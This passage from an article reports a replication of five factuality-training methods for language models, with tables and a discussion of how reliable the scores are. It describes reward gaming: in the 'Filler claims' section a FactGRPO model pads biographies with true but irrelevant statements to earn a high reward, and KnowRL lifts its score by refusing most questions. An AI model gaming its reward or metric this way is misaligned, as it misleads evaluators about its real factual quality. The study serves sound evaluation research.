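| FAITH | Change in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

Amatya and colleagues count FLAME's factuality gain as reproduced because its biographies were more precise than the standard model's (54.2% against 51.6%). But plain SFT reached 53.9%, so the rebuilt FLAME was barely more precise than a model with no preference training. The claim that FLAME improves factuality without reducing helpfulness failed more clearly, as its win rate dropped. Part of that drop may be due to substitutions in the repetition, since Lin and colleagues had not released their code or reward models and their original judge was no longer available.

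FactAlign did better than the table suggests. The released model's precision was 5.5 points higher than its base model's (Llama 3 8B Instruct), close to the 6.6-point gain that Huang and Chen reported. The retraining on Gemma 2B left out the general conversation data that the method mixes in. Huang and Chen had already shown that the gain disappears without this data, because the model overfits and starts to repeat itself. The failed retraining therefore confirms this finding but doesn't test the full method.

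KnowRL's score went up because the model attempted fewer questions, not because it knew more. Its SimpleQA accuracy excludes refusals, and the released model declined 93.0% of 500 questions, compared with 10.2% for the model it was trained from. It got two of about 35 attempts right, and the original got nine of about 449. Still, wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33, a large reduction in hallucination, while right answers fell by seven.

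Ren and colleagues report refusals separately in the 2026 version of their paper, and the change is milder. After training, the model declined 41% of SimpleQA questions, up from 20%. Wrong answers fell from 78% to 58%, and right answers stayed at about 1.7%.

Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL is sensitive to its training settings. With the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the published rate, the model refused 98% to 100% of questions by the end of training. It also collapsed without the initial supervised fine-tuning stage. With that stage and the published settings, it refused 0.2% of questions. Nobody outside the original group knows which settings produced the released model.

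The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. The number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9. One possible cause is that the released settings give no weight to the part of the reward that encourages detail. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this run what the full method would achieve.

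For FAITH, they left out the last stage, in which a second model corrects the answers with retrieved text, and compared their results with the published ones for the same stages. Their model almost never declined to answer, although its estimator classed between 17% and 56% of each question set as unknown. One would expect this from the published formula. The SFT stage doesn't teach refusal either, because it trains the model to give the correct answer even to questions classed as unknown.

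### One model, four tests

To compare the methods, Amatya and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each one. The short questions were 1,000 from SimpleQA and all 817 from TruthfulQA, and GPT-4o judged the answers. "Untrained" in the tables means the model as Meta released it. The rates of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates of right and declined answers.

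| Training | SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 / 47.6 / 10.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4 / 46.8 / 10.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5 / 45.4 / 11.1 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3 / 47.3 / 12.4 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1 / 40.1 / 36.8 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 80.1 / 2.9 |

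FactGRPO and FAITH made results much worse. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers more than tripled with FactGRPO and rose about sixfold with FAITH. Both methods also greatly reduced the number of right answers on TruthfulQA.

FLAME's result on SimpleQA depends on the scoring method. It produced 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones. Amatya and colleagues combine accuracy and attempted accuracy into a single score, which fell from 5.7 to 5.6. TruthRL's score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, would have risen from −12.0 to −8.5.

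The long answers were 495 biographies and replies to 253 requests for factual information. Amatya and colleagues scored them with the metric from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which extracts only verifiable claims and here checked each one against ten web search results. They then had a language model remove claims irrelevant to the prompt and calculated precision again, counting only relevant supported claims as correct.

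| Training | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: precision, relevant claims | Factual requests: supported claims | Factual requests: precision | Factual requests: precision, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 19.9 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 18.2 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 18.1 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
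| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 20.8 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 17.6 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. One of them, FAITH's precision on relevant claims in biographies, is an artefact of short output. FAITH's biographies averaged three words and less than one claim, while the untrained model's averaged 274 words. When the score also counts coverage, FAITH scores 3.6 and the untrained model 32.5.

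The other is a small but significant gain for FactGRPO, whose F1@20 on relevant claims in biographies rose from 32.5 to 34.2. Even this gain is no longer significant if K is 23 instead of 20.

FAITH's answers are brief because its training data consist of short answers to short questions. The SFT stage alone reduced biographies to three words, and they stayed that length after reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues think it is fair to test FAITH on long answers because its developers present it as a general method. However, Dong and colleagues define the task as giving a short answer to a factual question, so the SimpleQA and TruthfulQA results are better evidence against FAITH than the biographies are.

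### Filler claims

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it might have no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named a few famous designers. The answer contained almost nothing about Suarez, but the factuality part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1. A request for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin produced a short history of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

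Amatya and colleagues call such true but irrelevant statements filler claims. FactGRPO's reward includes a term for overall quality that should discourage them, but in the released settings that term adds at most 0.1. The model that wrote these two answers was trained without it. A second run with it gave nearly the same results on every test.

The problem was known before FactGRPO. *Core* (2024) describes two tricks that raise claim precision: stating vague, trivially true facts, and repeating or paraphrasing the facts most likely to be right. Amatya and colleagues also found the second trick. In one FactAlign biography, the metric twice counted the claim that a woman was a community leader, because the two versions differed by one letter.

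Filler clearly raises the reward, but the evidence that this short training run taught the models to write it is mixed. Every method that gave long answers produced filler in 36% to 46% of biographies, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model and only 4.1 for FactGRPO. On the factual requests, FactGRPO lost more, 15.3 points against the untrained model's 12.7.

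### Little change after supervised fine-tuning

Amatya and colleagues also tested four of the methods after SFT alone. The fifth, FactAlign, has no separate SFT stage because it starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The reinforcement learning or preference training that followed SFT changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than three points. None of the differences was significant.

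Most of the harm on short questions was therefore already present after SFT. FactGRPO's SFT model declined to answer 41.6% of SimpleQA questions, about half as many as the untrained model, and FAITH's declined to answer 0.1%. SFT on correct answers also removed all refusals in TruthRL's experiments.

FactGRPO's reinforcement learning did change individual answers, turning 38 wrong TruthfulQA answers into right ones and 42 right answers into wrong ones. Methods that train on fresh answers (KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH) performed about the same as those that train on answers collected beforehand (FLAME and FactAlign).

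These results don't show that the later stage is useless in general. FactGRPO's reinforcement learning ran for only about a tenth of its original length. FLAME's preference training raised the win rate from 19.3% to 37.7% in the 70-billion-parameter repetition, although it slightly lowered precision on biographies.

### How reliable are the scores?

The choice of K alone can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of two biographies, the long one has 18 supported claims out of 24 and the short one 9 out of 10. With K = 20, the long one scores 82 and the short one 60. With K = 5, both have full recall, and the long one scores 86 and the short one 95. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims across the models they compare, so adding a model that writes very little changes every model's score. In an earlier round of scoring, the untrained model's F1 on the same biographies was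 44.2 with K = 5 and 33.1 with K = 29. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid depending on K by reporting the number of supported claims instead of recall.

Other choices matter about as much:

- **Evidence.** When the checker used the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The ranking changed too. FLAME and FactGRPO moved above the untrained model, and FactGRPO's lead was significant.
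- **Claim extraction.** Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half of the time.
- **Empty answers.** An answer with no claims counts as 0% precise. If such answers are left out, FAITH's precision on factual requests jumps from 10.1% to 78.1%.
- **The judge.** Replacing GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the others.

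Metrics that compare words are even weaker. The FLAME and KnowRL papers both score TruthfulQA answers partly by their word overlap with reference answers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a test of ten metrics on deliberately corrupted summaries. ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, sometimes scored a summary higher when it contained more errors.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether web evidence supported a claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, VeriScore's label matched theirs 84% of the time. It was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for all claims, the untrained model's average biography would contain about 17 supported claims instead of 12. This estimate is rough because the sample was balanced between accepted and rejected claims and excluded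 those the two researchers disagreed about.

The relevance filter has a similar fault. The annotators agreed that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but that only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so it probably overcounts filler. They also judged that 24 of the 300 "claims", such as a bare song title, were not claims.

Errors like these affect every method's score, so they partly cancel out in a comparison. But they also add noise, which could easily hide a real improvement of one or two points.

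### What the shared tests leave open

The shared tests used one model with 8 billion parameters, trained once with each method and mostly for less time than in the original papers. The results might differ for a larger model or a longer run. The tests also used LoRA, which matters less for KnowRL and FAITH, whose developers used it too, than for FLAME and FactGRPO, whose developers did not.

The starting model also left little room for improvement on SimpleQA by teaching it to decline, because it already declined 81% of the questions and answered only 15% wrongly. KnowRL's original model had declined only 10% to 20% of SimpleQA questions. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 to refuse some questions, so the "untrained" model is a demanding baseline. FLAME claimed an improvement over standard training, not over a finished chat model.

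FLAME was also at a disadvantage because Amatya and colleagues reused the training data from their 70-billion-parameter repetition. FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers, to avoid training it on facts it lacks. The 8-billion-parameter model instead learned from answers by people and by Llama 2 70B, which may well contain such facts.

For these reasons, the shared tests are weak evidence about what the methods can do at full scale. They are better evidence that the published gains don't transfer easily to another model on a modest budget, which is how many developers would use the methods. The findings for the released FactAlign and KnowRL models are the strongest, because shortcuts in the retraining can't explain them.

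Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about differences between the papers and the released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied when the study came out. They supplied the data for the missing correction stage, but it arrived too late for the experiments, and they confirmed that they had lost the stage's settings for Llama 3. None of the five groups appears to have responded publicly by early December 2026.
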